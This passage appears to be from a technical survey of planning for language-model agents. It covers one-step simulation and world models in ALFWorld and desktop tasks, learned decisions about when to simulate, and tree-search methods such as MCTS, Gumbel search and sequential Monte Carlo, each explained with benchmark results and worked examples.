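| Its own simulations, shuffled among the actions | −5.2 | −7.1 | −8.2 |
| The true next observation | +11.0 | +8.4 | +8.1 |
| True observations, shuffled among the actions | −11.5 | −10.8 | −11.1 |
| True observations with success and failure swapped | −9.7 | −7.5 | −9.8 |

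The models' own simulations made almost no difference to accuracy, while true observations raised it by 8 to 11 points. Shuffled and swapped notes lowered accuracy by 5 to 12 points, so the scorer did use the notes' content.

The main reason was that a simulation helped only if it correctly predicted whether an action would work at all. Llama described 86% of the impossible actions as succeeding. In one game, it was already at the garbage can that held the CD it needed. Without notes, it correctly rated taking the CD highest, at 7.34, and rated going to the garbage can at 6.82. Its simulation of going to the garbage can described arriving and finding the CD, which raised that action's rating to 7.47, above the rating for taking the CD. With the environment's true response, "Nothing happens", the rating for going to the garbage can fell to 5.04.

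Qwen and Gemma described only about a quarter of the impossible actions as succeeding, but their simulations were more accurate when the scorer had already ranked the impossible action last, which is when they were least needed. In those decisions, Qwen's simulations predicted the failure 84% of the time and Gemma's 80%, compared with 62% for both in the other decisions.

Asking the models to check an action's preconditions before simulating it didn't solve the problem. With this check, Llama described only 32% of the impossible actions as succeeding, but it also rejected a quarter of the possible ones, and its accuracy stayed about the same. The largest gain was 1.3 points, for Qwen.

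To test why the true observations helped, Chen and Chen hid the lists of newly visible objects but still told the models whether the action had worked. Llama kept 7.2 points of its 11.0-point gain, while Qwen and Gemma, the two larger models, kept only about 2.5 of their 8. The larger models had gained mostly from learning what was inside things, which they could not have known. In 572 of the decisions, the best action was to visit or open a place the agent hadn't yet seen. True observations raised accuracy on these by 18 to 21 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by between −3.0 and +2.1 points.

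Simulations helped when they came from a stronger model than the scorer. With Qwen's simulations, Llama's accuracy rose by 5.0 points, and the share of its choices that were impossible fell from 20.7% to 12.5%. The same simulations did not help Gemma, and Llama's simulations lowered the accuracy of both larger models. However, Llama's accuracy with Qwen's simulations was only 72.6%, compared with 85.3% when Qwen chose on its own. If the stronger model is going to run anyway, it makes more sense to use its choice.

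### The gain over whole episodes

Chen and Chen also had the two larger models play 134 new games from start to finish, with up to 40 steps each. They left out Llama because it solved too few games in a trial run. At each step the model sampled eight actions, kept up to four different ones, scored them with the notes and took the highest-scoring one. The results below are percentages of games solved.

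| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on the first choice, with no scoring | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Scoring without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
| Notes on each action's purpose | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Notes recalling earlier observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| The model's own simulations | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| True next observations | 88.8 | 77.6 |

The simulations that had not helped with single decisions now added 9.0 points for Qwen (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 14.2). They did about as well as the true observations, since 90.3% and 88.8% differ by only two games.

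This is puzzling because most of what Qwen predicted was wrong. When it followed a simulation that placed the object it needed in a place it hadn't visited, the object was there only 32% of the time. But without lookahead, the agent found the object on only 16% of first visits, so the simulations were still reasonable guesses about where things are usually kept. They also reduced return visits from 39% to 32% of moves, and games took 13.7 steps on average instead of 17.3.

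Most of the benefit didn't require prediction. Notes that repeated what the agent had last seen at the place an action would take it to, or recorded that it hadn't been there, recovered 6.0 of Qwen's 9.0 points. Chen and Chen conclude that a self-simulation mainly restates what the model already believes about an action at the moment of choosing, so the scorer doesn't have to search a long history. The notes do have to match their actions. When Chen and Chen shuffled the simulations, Qwen's success rate fell to 76.1%.

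This would also explain why the simulations didn't help with single decisions. Half of those decisions came within the first three steps of a game, when there was little history to search.

Limited memory may also be part of the explanation, because the prompts included only the last ten steps. In one game, Qwen without notes visited twelve shelves looking for a watch, searched a few other places and then visited all twelve shelves again. By then its first visits were no longer in the prompt. The recalled notes could restore those facts, and a better memory might do the same without any lookahead.

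The results for Gemma are weaker. Scoring without notes made it perform worse than acting on its first choice, and simulations only brought it back to about the level of its first choice. Recalled notes added 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

The study covers one text environment with fixed rules, one step of lookahead and three open models, and each set of episodes ran only once. Qwen ran with its thinking mode off, so it didn't reason at length before rating an action. A model that reasons at length might recall the relevant facts without a note, in which case simulation would help less. Websites are less predictable than ALFWorld, so the results could differ there.

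### A simulator the agent can choose to use

In these experiments the planner attached a note to every candidate, but an agent could instead decide when to simulate. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with nine models that read images as well as text. The models had four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a target in a 3D building, moving objects with a robot arm, and pushing boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban. The simulator was a copy of the environment, so its predictions were exact.

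Each model attempted the tasks without the simulator, with the option of using it, and with instructions to simulate before every real action. The table shows average success for six of the models and how often they used the simulator at least once when it was optional.

| Model | Used it when optional | No simulator | Optional | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
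| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

Only the two GPT-5 models did better on average with the option to simulate, and only slightly. GPT-5's gains came from the frozen lake, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89%, and from Sokoban, where it rose from 6% to 14%. Llama-4-Maverick simulated in nearly every task, and its performance fell the most.

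Qian and colleagues also tested the models on questions about pictures, with a video generator as the simulator. All the models except the two Llama models used it for fewer than one question in ten, and GPT-5 never used it. Average accuracy hardly changed.

According to Qian and colleagues, agents misused about 15% of the predictions they received. Typical failures were repeating the same action and continually replanning without making progress. Episodes with more simulations also succeeded less often, but this may be because agents simulate more when a task is difficult.

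Some of the losses came from the rules of the test, under which each simulation used one of the agent's 15 turns. When simulation was mandatory, GPT-4o-mini ran an average of 12.3 simulations per task, which left it fewer than three turns to act, and its success rate fell from 27% to 4%. At least one prompt also called the simulator "predictive, not authoritative", which may have led models to discount predictions that were exact. The study therefore shows that these models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, didn't use a simulator effectively without training, but accurate predictions may still help an agent.

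### Training a model to decide when to simulate

In *WM-R1*, Han and Qian (2026) used reinforcement learning to teach a 7-billion-parameter model that operates a phone to use predicted outcomes when choosing its actions. While reasoning, the model can propose a tap and call a separate world model, which draws the screen that would follow. If the tap would miss the search bar, for example, the model can adjust it before tapping the real screen.

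The reward is mainly for completing the task, with a small term for the number of calls. Using fewer calls than average raises the reward for a successful attempt and lowers it for a failed one, so the model also learns not to skip simulations it might have needed. During training, the average number of calls per task fell from about 4.2 to 1.8, while the average reward rose from 0.15 to 0.52.

The original model completed 22.4% of the phone tasks in AndroidWorld. Adding the world model without training raised this to 28.7%, and training raised it to 39.8%. Removing the reward term for the number of calls lowered the result to 37.2%, so learning when to simulate accounts for only a small part of the gain. The rest could come from training in general, since a similar model trained with reinforcement learning but without a world model reached 30.8%.

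Deciding how far ahead to look can be part of the same skill. *SR²AM*, the system that Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) present in *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, makes this decision inside a single language model's reasoning. At each turn, a stage called the configurator decides whether to make a new plan, continue the existing one or act without planning. If a plan is needed, the planner writes down the current situation, the proposed actions and the state it expects after each one. The actor then reasons freely and takes the next action. If $u$ is the configurator's decision and $c$ the plan, the policy is

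$$\pi(a|s)=\sum_{u,c}p(a|s,c)\;p(c|s,u)\;p(u|s).$$

To create training examples, Deng and colleagues took reasoning written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and had another model mark where planning was necessary and write out the plans. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 10,800 of these examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers.

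On eleven benchmarks of maths, science, data tables and web research, SR²AM averaged 71.3%. It used 26% to 95% fewer reasoning tokens than other agents of similar size that scored at least 60%. The best of those agents, MiroThinker, scored 74.2% with about twice as many tokens as SR²AM (11,295 per task, compared with 5,518).

But comparing different systems can't show whether the simulated states are what helps. For that, Deng and colleagues removed parts of the training data and tested each version on 330 questions, three times each:

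| Training | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Full method, before reinforcement learning | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Plans without predicted states | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| No option to skip planning | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| Plans only, without free reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning, without plans | 65.3% | 3,844 |
| Full method, after reinforcement learning | 72.8% | 5,414 |

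Removing the predicted states lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points, which could easily be chance on 330 questions. Letting the model skip planning reduced token use by about a tenth. Training on the original reasoning gave nearly the same accuracy as the full method with 22% fewer tokens, so explicit planning wasn't the more efficient choice at this stage.

Reinforcement learning made the model plan further ahead, but only slightly more often. The share of turns with a plan of two or more steps rose from 5.3% to 14.9%, while the share with no plan fell from 15.6% to 13.6%.

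The structure may also make reinforcement learning more efficient. After 400 training steps, an 8-billion-parameter version of SR²AM scored 56.2%. The model it was built on, trained the same way without the structure, scored 47.6% and used about 50% more tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because SR²AM had first learned from a stronger model's examples. When the structured and unstructured training data both came from the same stronger model, training on the structured data gave scores 1.2 to 3.5 points higher before any reinforcement learning.

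Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the predicted states were correct. Their gains could therefore come from writing about an action, as Qwen's did in ALFWorld even though most of the imagined contents were wrong.

Other work supports selective simulation. *When and How Much to Imagine* (2026) found that always imagining extra views of a scene wasted computation and sometimes misled a model answering spatial questions. *Imagine-then-Plan* (2026) adjusts how far an agent looks ahead according to its goal and estimated progress.

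### When a prediction should change the action

Even a useful prediction shouldn't always override the policy. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Frontier*, derive a rule for when it should. Suppose the policy would choose $a_0$ and the simulation favours $a_1$. Let $\hat Q$ be the action values estimated with the world model, and let $b(a)$ be the largest error that estimate could have for action $a$. The agent switches only if

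$$\hat Q(s,a_1)-\hat Q(s,a_0)\;>\;b(a_1)+b(a_0).$$

The true value of $a_1$ must then be higher, so the switch satisfies the condition of the policy improvement theorem. Otherwise, the agent keeps its original choice and loses only the computation. If the simulated estimates are 0.70 for $a_1$ and 0.60 for $a_0$, and each could be off by up to 0.08, the gap of 0.10 is less than the combined possible error of 0.16, so the agent should stay with $a_0$.

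The rule also explains why a world model's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its usefulness. A tiny error can reverse the order of two actions that are nearly equal in value, while a large error in predicting an advertisement on the page may not affect the choice.

On three benchmarks for calling software tools, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% on its own, 50.8% when it always followed the world model, and 91.6% with the rule. Part of this gain may come from the method's extra checks on cases the rule leaves undecided. In practice, $b$ is difficult to find because doing so requires a set of past decisions whose true outcomes are available.

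An agent may also be able to get the missing information with less compute than simulation takes. In *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared simulation with written tutorials on 360 tasks in ordinary desktop software. To produce perfect predictions, they saved the state of a virtual machine, tried each action, took real screenshots and then restored the machine.

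Without a tutorial, an agent built on Qwen3-VL-32B completed 43.8% of tasks within 15 steps. Real screenshots of the next two steps, which amount to perfect predictions, raised this to 48.0%, while predictions in words changed the 43.8% baseline by between −3.7 and +1.1 points. A tutorial for the task raised completion to 51.7%, and adding real screenshots did not raise it further (49.4% to 51.6%).

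The agent also made poor use of the screenshots. According to another model's analysis, its most common failure was misjudging whether the task was complete, and it often stopped too early. Better predictions can't fix that, but a judge trained to compare future states might.

Simulation is therefore most promising when the outcome depends on something the simulator knows and the policy doesn't. A world model trained on records of an unfamiliar program can supply rules that the policy has never learned, but not facts that nobody has observed yet, such as the contents of a closed drawer. To learn what is in the drawer, an agent has to open it, either in the real environment or in an exact copy. If the only available simulator is the policy model, a short reminder of what the agent has already seen is worth trying first, because writing it takes no extra model call.

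## Tree search over several steps

Most of the agents described so far look one step ahead and leave later choices to the original policy. A *tree search* also explores what could follow each action, and what could follow that, before choosing the first action.

### What a second step adds

In the earlier example of the integral, the three opening moves led to a correct answer 40%, 70% and 50% of the time. Those rates assume that the model picks its next step in its usual way. Suppose each opening allows two next steps:

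| Opening move | Success after each next step | With the usual next step | With the best next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.50 or 0.30, each picked half the time | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| By parts | 0.80 or 0.60, each picked half the time | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Series | 0.95 (picked 40% of the time) or 0.20 (60%) | 0.50 | 0.95 |

A one-step search opens with integration by parts and succeeds only 80% of the time, even if it searches again at the second step. A two-step search opens with the series expansion and succeeds 95% of the time, because it also chooses the step after the expansion, which usually goes wrong without search.

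Such a search solves the smaller decision problem that Oren and colleagues describe, in which the policy can change only in a limited set of states, $S$. If an action leads outside $S$, the reward collected before the process returns to $S$ counts towards that action. An optimal policy for this problem has the highest value, from every state, among all policies that differ from the old one only inside $S$.

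Building this problem exactly requires knowing what happens outside $S$. A search normally stops at the edge instead, and credits each state it reaches there with the old policy's value $V^\pi$. Let $V_{\text{search}}$ be the result of searching perfectly inside $S$ in this way, and $\bar\pi$ the policy that follows from it. Oren and colleagues prove that

$$\max_a Q^\pi(s,a)\;\le\;V_{\text{search}}(s)\;\le\;V^{\bar\pi}(s)\;\le\;\text{the best value possible by changing only } S.$$

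Searching deeper is therefore at least as good as the best single step, and the resulting policy does at least as well as the search predicts. The last three quantities are equal if the process can't return to $S$ after leaving it. Written reasoning meets this condition because the text only gets longer, so a continuation that has left the search tree never rejoins it.

If an agent can revisit a state, a one-step choice may be poor even when the policy can change in only one state. In their counterexample, one action ends the task with a reward of 0, another ends it with a reward of 10, and a third gives a reward of 9 and returns to the same state. The old policy always takes the first action, and rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. One-step comparison favors the second action, with a value of 10, over the third, with a value of 9, because the old policy would end the task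 with a reward of 0 on the next step. Always taking the third action is worth $9/(1-0.9)=90$.

These results assume exact values and predictions. With a learned world model, errors build up along each branch, so *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026) keeps its tree shallow. It samples several actions in each state and several next states for each action. With four actions and two next states, for example, a tree has eight branches after one step and 512 after three.

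### Monte Carlo tree search

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) spends most of its computation on moves that look good, but keeps checking the others in case their early estimates were wrong. AlphaGo and its successors, including AlphaZero, used MCTS to choose their moves.

The search repeats a cycle called a *simulation*. In the selection stage, it starts from the current state (the root of the tree) and follows the highest-scoring action at each point until it reaches a state it has not yet expanded. It expands that state by adding the possible next actions to the tree. It then evaluates the state, either by playing to the end with a rollout or by using a value model. Finally, it backs up the result by updating the average value and visit count of every action on the path from the root.

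AlphaZero's selection score, known as PUCT, is

$$Q(s,a)+c\,\pi(a|s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n(a)},$$

where $Q$ is the average result so far, $n(a)$ is the number of visits to action $a$, $N$ is the total number of visits to all actions in that state, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. The second term is a bonus for actions that the policy likes and the search has rarely tried. It shrinks each time the search tries the action, and grows slowly while the search tries others.

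The table traces this rule on the integral's opening moves, with $c=1$. The priors are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and every unvisited move starts with an assumed value of 0.50. For simplicity, each simulation returns exactly 0.4, 0.7 or 0.5, depending on the opening. (In a real search the results vary, and they improve as the search finds better continuations.)

| Simulation | Score: substitution | Score: by parts | Score: series | Visits afterwards |
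|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.91 | 0.64 | 1, 2, 0 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 2, 2, 0 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 2, 3, 0 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 2, 4, 0 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 4, 7, 1 |

The prior breaks the tie in the first simulation. In the fourth, the search returns to substitution despite its low average, because the policy gave it such a high prior. The search doesn't try the series expansion until the twelfth simulation.

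After running its simulations, AlphaZero chooses its move using the visit counts. It either takes the most visited action or samples one with probability proportional to some power of its visit count. Counts are less sensitive than averages to a single lucky result, since an action is visited many times only if it scores well repeatedly.

### Visit counts as a policy update

The PUCT formula began as a hand-made heuristic. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a problem much like the one behind the regularised update. The visit frequencies track the distribution $y$ that maximises

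$$\sum_a y(a)\,Q(s,a)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,y),\qquad \lambda=\frac{c\sqrt N}{A+N},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions. The two policies appear in the opposite order inside the KL divergence, which changes the shape of the solution from an exponential to a fraction:

$$y(a)=\frac{\lambda\,\pi(a|s)}{\alpha-Q(s,a)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Since $\lambda$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, a longer search relies more on its own estimates and less on the prior.

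If this target stayed fixed during the search, the visit frequencies would differ from it by at most

$$\frac{A-1}{A+N}$$

for any action, counting one extra visit for each. After the twelve simulations above, the target is 0.33, 0.59 and 0.07, while the visit frequencies are 0.33, 0.53 and 0.13. The largest gap is 0.06, and the limit is $2/15$, or 0.13. In a real search the target moves as the estimates of $Q$ change, so the formula is only a guide.

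The guarantee is weak when there are few simulations. With 24 actions, the limit is 0.31 for 50 simulations and 0.68 for ten. Grill and colleagues point out that a search may also need many more visits before the counts reflect a promising action found late. They therefore compute $y$ directly from the estimated values and act on it instead of the visit counts. In their experiments, this performed consistently well across simulation budgets, while visit counts did badly with few simulations.

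A very short search can even make the policy worse. After one simulation in the example, the search has visited only substitution, which succeeds 40% of the time, while the policy without search succeeds 50% of the time. This happens because the search hasn't tried the alternatives, even though its value estimates are correct. *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel* (Danihelka, Guez and colleagues, 2022) identified this failure in AlphaZero, which may not improve its policy unless it visits every action at the root.

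### Gumbel sampling and sequential halving

Their remedy builds on a sampling method that adds an independent random number $g(a)$ from a Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each action's probability, then takes the action with the highest total, $f(a)=g(a)+\log\pi(a|s)$. This action is an exact sample from the policy. Taking the actions with the eight highest totals gives a sample of eight without replacement.

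The search then adds a term that increases with each candidate's estimated value and picks the candidate with the highest new total. Any candidate that overtakes the original winner had a lower $f$, so it must have a higher estimated value. If the value estimates are exact, no draw of the random numbers can make the choice worse, so the expected value at the root can't fall. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025) notes that this guarantee holds even with a minimal number of simulations.

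*Sequential halving* decides how to divide the simulations among the candidates. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs*, illustrate it with eight actions and 24 simulations. Three rounds of eight simulations each reduce the eight candidates to one:

- In the first round, each of the eight actions gets one simulation, and the search drops the four with the lowest totals.
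- In the second, each of the remaining four gets two, and the search drops two more.
- In the third, the last two get four each, and the one with the higher total wins.

The two finalists get seven simulations each, compared with three if the budget were split equally among all eight. If the results vary independently, this cuts the standard error of the finalists' averages by about a third. The method suits a choice with a fixed budget, where only the final decision matters. PUCT derives from methods designed to also keep the total loss low during the trials, so it tends to avoid testing actions that look bad.

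In this version, the added term is the estimated value multiplied by the sum of 50 and the largest visit count. After one visit to each action, a value higher by 0.1 has the same effect as a prior about 160 times higher, so the values largely determine the outcome.

Danihelka and colleagues' method uses the same multiplier for every action in a state. Oren and colleagues added their adjustment for uncertainty, which gives rarely visited actions a smaller multiplier. After equal training on 9×9 Go, the adjusted program was on average 108 Elo points stronger than the original, which corresponds to scoring about 65% against it. Adding a network that predicts each action's value separately raised the lead to 277 points.

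### What changes for text

A language model can't list every possible next sentence the way a Go program can list every legal move. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (2021) introduced Sampled MuZero, a version of this search that plans over a small sample of actions from the policy. In searches over text, the model likewise writes several possible next steps at each point. These become the branches, and the search rescales their probabilities to add up to one.

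Coverage at every branch then limits search. If the model writes the needed step 10% of the time, eight samples miss it 43% of the time, and running more simulations below those eight branches won't add the missing step.

Longer steps make the tree shallower, but there are more ways to write each one. Ugadiarov and colleagues end a step at each line break and cap the tree's depth.

Each simulation also takes much more compute in text than in Go. A Go network scores every legal move in one pass, while a language model writes each candidate step token by token, and a value model then reads it. If a step takes 30 tokens and each simulation adds eight steps, 50 simulations take 12,000 tokens, enough for 40 complete answers of 300 tokens each. The simulations also depend on one another's results, so they are harder to run in parallel than independent samples.

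Most of this work starts from Tree of Thoughts and LATS, both from 2023. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes Tree of Thoughts, like RAP, as treating reasoning as a search over intermediate states. It describes LATS as extending the idea to agents that alternate between reasoning, acting and observing the results. LATS combines Monte Carlo tree search with the model's check of its own work. *Lookahead-R* (2026) criticises such methods because they must query the environment for feedback, which takes too much computation when an agent is choosing among many software tools.

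A third system from 2023, LLM-MCTS, has a language model propose actions and predict their results while a standard tree search selects which to explore. In their survey, Li and colleagues credit it with a division of labour that many later systems copied. One of these, LWM-Planner, extracts facts from the agent's past experience and includes them when it proposes, simulates and rates actions, so its planning can improve without changing the model's weights.

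### When more search lowers accuracy

By 2024, AlphaZero-style search with a trained value model had clearly beaten ordinary sampling from small language models, using only 5 to 15 simulations. Ugadiarov and colleagues tested larger numbers of simulations. They fine-tuned Llama2-7B on grade-school maths (GSM8K) and the Game of 24, then trained a value network on up to 51 of the model's own solutions to each training problem. Their method, ReSCALE, keeps both networks but replaces PUCT at the root with Gumbel sampling and sequential halving.

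| Method | Budget | GSM8K | Game of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero-style search | Small | 56.0% | 74.4% |
| | Medium | 56.7% | 84.3% |
| | Large | 53.6% | 82.9% |
| ReSCALE | Small | 55.1% | 71.6% |
| | Medium | 57.9% | 83.4% |
| | Large | 58.4% | 85.3% |
| Best-of-32 | | 53.4% | 54.1% |

On GSM8K, the large searches used 16,000 to 18,000 tokens per problem, and best-of-32 used 3,500. With its largest budget, the AlphaZero-style search used roughly five times as many tokens as best-of-32 and did about as well. Its small searches used at most 2,000 tokens and did better than best-of-32.

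When Ugadiarov and colleagues examined the search trees that led to wrong answers, they found that the search had spent most of its visits on a few actions. Larger budgets made this worse. Because the search chooses the most visited action, it passes over better actions that received few visits. Errors in the value network probably contribute, since the search visits overrated actions more often early on. But they can't be the whole explanation, because ReSCALE uses the same value network and kept improving as the budget grew.

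With 50 simulations and up to 24 branches at each point, ReSCALE reached 60.1% on GSM8K. Sequential halving mattered most, since replacing it with PUCT at the root lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, while removing the Gumbel noise lowered it by 1.7.

The averages overstate the gain from a larger budget. Each figure in the table averages over several settings of width, depth and number of simulations. The best single small setting of the AlphaZero-style search scored 58.8% on GSM8K and 86.7% on the Game of 24, both slightly above ReSCALE's average with a large budget. Picking the best setting after seeing the results inflates its score, but a developer who can tune a small search may not need a large one. ReSCALE's main advantage is that extra computation doesn't lower its accuracy. These results also come from Llama2-7B, a small 2023 model far weaker than current ones, so we can't assume that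 the same percentages apply to a model that already reasons at length.

### The same idea in different words

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the search's use of visit counts. In one of their trees, the model had already explored a solution by substitution eight times. Two new branches then had one visit each, so the visit count treated them as equally new, even though one reworded the same substitution and the other took a different approach, using a product identity.

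They use UCT, an older selection rule that gives each branch an exploration bonus of $c\sqrt{\log(N+1)/n(a)}$. With $c=1$ and these ten visits, the familiar branch gets a bonus of 0.55 and each new branch gets 1.55, so the reworded branch's bonus is nearly three times the original's.

Zhang and colleagues work out the cost of this for a single choice repeated $T$ times. A rule of this type tries an action whose average reward is $\Delta$ below the best about $2\log T/\Delta^2$ times, and each try loses $\Delta$. If every inferior idea $c$ comes in $m_c$ wordings with separate counts, the total loss grows as

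$$2\log T\sum_c \frac{m_c}{\Delta_c}.$$

When all wordings of an idea share one count, $m_c$ becomes 1. If each idea has five wordings, keeping separate counts therefore makes the long-run loss five times as large. A similar result has been proved for trees. Both results hold in the limit of very many trials, but a search over text may run only a few dozen.

Their method, LPC-MCTS, replaces the counts with an estimate of how familiar a piece of reasoning is. Each time a pattern of internal activity occurs in the language model, the method pairs it with a new list of random +1s and −1s and trains a small extra layer to predict the list. After $n$ occurrences, the best possible prediction for each entry is the average of its $n$ values, whose expected square is $1/n$. A small output therefore indicates a familiar pattern, and similar patterns give similar outputs even if the words differ.

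The table gives average accuracy on five sets of competition maths problems. DAPO is a reinforcement learning method without tree search.

| Model | Training | Ordinary sampling | MCTS with visit counts | MCTS with learned counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on examples | 10.0% | 12.4% | |
| | DAPO | 21.6% | 27.5% | |
| | LPC-MCTS | 24.3% | 29.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuned on examples | 30.5% | 27.4% | |
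| | DAPO | 52.0% | 59.7% | |
| | LPC-MCTS | 54.0% | 63.8% | 66.5% |

Search lowered the accuracy of the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B by 3 points. After reinforcement learning, search raised the same model's accuracy by nearly 8 points. Without an answer key or reward model, these searches gave +1 to answers in the largest group of matching answers and −1 to the rest, so a search can reinforce a common mistake. The comparison doesn't include a majority vote over independent samples, which would show how much of the gain depends on the tree.

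Learned counts added 3.8 and 2.7 points when the trained policy stayed the same. They added only about half a point on questions that required looking things up. Trees for those questions averaged fewer than two distinct opening branches, compared with four in maths, so there was little duplication to remove.

The reason for the gain in maths is less clear than the theory suggests. The extra layer doesn't change while the model is answering, so its counts reflect what was familiar in training, not what the current search has already tried. In a separate test, 16 updates on one branch raised the counts of other branches with the same idea by only 5.5%. The gain may come from the learned counts steering the search towards approaches that the model rarely used in training.

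### Searching within a token budget

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, says search uses more compute than any other form of planning and reports growing doubt about whether it is worth using that much. The fairest comparison gives every method the same number of tokens.

In *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026) did this with budgets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 output tokens per problem. A reward model scored the steps, and each method returned its highest-scoring complete answer. The table shows accuracy on the hardest level of MATH-500, averaged over the three budgets.

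| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, no search | 22.4% | 49.3% | 73.1% |
| Repeated sampling | 42.7% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| Ordinary MCTS | 39.0% | 64.5% | 75.8% |
| Budget-guided MCTS | 43.4% | 69.1% | 79.8% |

With all three models, ordinary tree search did worse than sampling complete answers. One common problem is that the search keeps opening new branches near the root until late in the budget, when too few tokens remain to finish them. In an extreme case, a different tree search with Llama completed fewer than one answer on average across an entire set of 60 competition problems, despite having 10,000 tokens for each problem.

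Budget-guided MCTS, their method, changes its behaviour as the budget runs down. Let $\rho$ be the fraction of tokens left. The search multiplies the exploration bonus by $\rho$, so it explores less and less. It also adds a bonus for depth to every unfinished branch,

$$(1-\rho)\,\frac{\text{depth of the branch}}{\text{usual depth of a complete answer}}.$$

For a branch halfway to an answer, this bonus is 0.05 with 90% of the budget left and 0.45 with 10% left. The search also scores opening a new branch against continuing an old one. The score for a new branch is higher if the existing branches look good on average or differ widely in quality. The part of that score that depends on differences in quality also shrinks as $\rho$ shrinks.

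The new method's gains over repeated sampling on MATH-500 range from 0.7 to 3.3 points. On 60 AIME problems, using Qwen3-32B and 30,000 tokens, it solved 35.0%, compared with 30.6% for repeated sampling and 30.0% for ordinary MCTS, a difference of about three problems. With Llama, its trees contained 414 correct answers, compared with 144 for ordinary MCTS, but it solved only 10.6% of the problems, compared with 8.9%. Most of the extra correct answers must have been to problems the search had already solved.

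The budgets also exclude the reward model's compute. Tree search needs a score at every step, while repeated sampling needs only one per complete answer, so the small advantage over sampling could disappear at equal total compute. Qwen3-32B ran with its reasoning mode off because long reasoning would have used up much of the budget.

Tree search did much better in a further test on 120 physics questions, where ordinary MCTS with Qwen2.5-7B averaged 23.7% and repeated sampling averaged 14.7%. But to score an unfinished solution, Miyamoto and colleagues had the model complete it five times and checked the results against the answer key, which a real user wouldn't have. The result suggests that tree search becomes much more useful when the scores of unfinished work are accurate. In the maths tests, the reward model's scores were mostly near 0 or 1, which gave the search little help in ranking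 promising steps.

### Sequential Monte Carlo

*Sequential Monte Carlo* (SMC) explores several paths without keeping a tree. It maintains a fixed number of partial answers, called *particles*. The model extends each by a step, and a scorer gives each a weight. SMC then draws a new set from these in proportion to their weights, copying strong particles and dropping weak ones.

Suppose four particles have estimated values of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 after their first step. On average, the next set contains two copies of the first, one of the second, and a total of one copy of the other two. All the particles can advance in parallel, and memory grows only with the number of particles. In practice, as *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes, the values come from a learned reward model, so they are only approximate.

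Repeated copying eventually leaves every particle descended from the same first step, so the search can no longer revise that step. This is called *path degeneracy*, and it happens even if the scores contain no information. With 16 equally weighted particles, random redrawing leaves a single surviving ancestor after about 30 rounds on average. Informative scores usually make this happen sooner.

In *Twice Sequential Monte Carlo for Tree Search*, Oren, de Vries and colleagues (2026) prove that with exact values and an exact world model, each extra step of depth improves the policy that the search aims for. But a limited number of particles estimates that policy less reliably as depth grows. Their method therefore keeps a running value for every first action, even after that action's particles have died out. It also uses sequential halving, which keeps half the first actions in each round and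 doubles the particles for each one kept. On a range of reinforcement learning tasks, the method improved with depth while ordinary SMC got worse. They did not test it on text.

Language models also need to recover from early mistakes. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) tested SMC on 82 programming tasks with Qwen2.5-7B. Best-of-N and a version of SMC guided only by reward soon stopped improving as the token budget grew. The paper's own method, which also tries to rewrite weak particles, kept gaining accuracy. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies SMC to models that fill in many tokens at a time instead of writing from left to right, and weights the particles by the model's own confidence. Using four particles instead of one raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 49.3% to 52.1% for one model and from 51.9% to 56.4% for another.

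*NeSyFS* (2026) compared a particle method with an exhaustive tree search on the agent benchmarks ALFWorld and WebShop. The tree had six branches at each step and was five steps deep, so a single decision had up to 7,776 endpoints. The tree search can reach a slightly higher success rate because it evaluates more possible futures, but it uses far more tokens. The particle method evaluates the same number of states at every step, so the number of evaluations grows only in proportion to depth.

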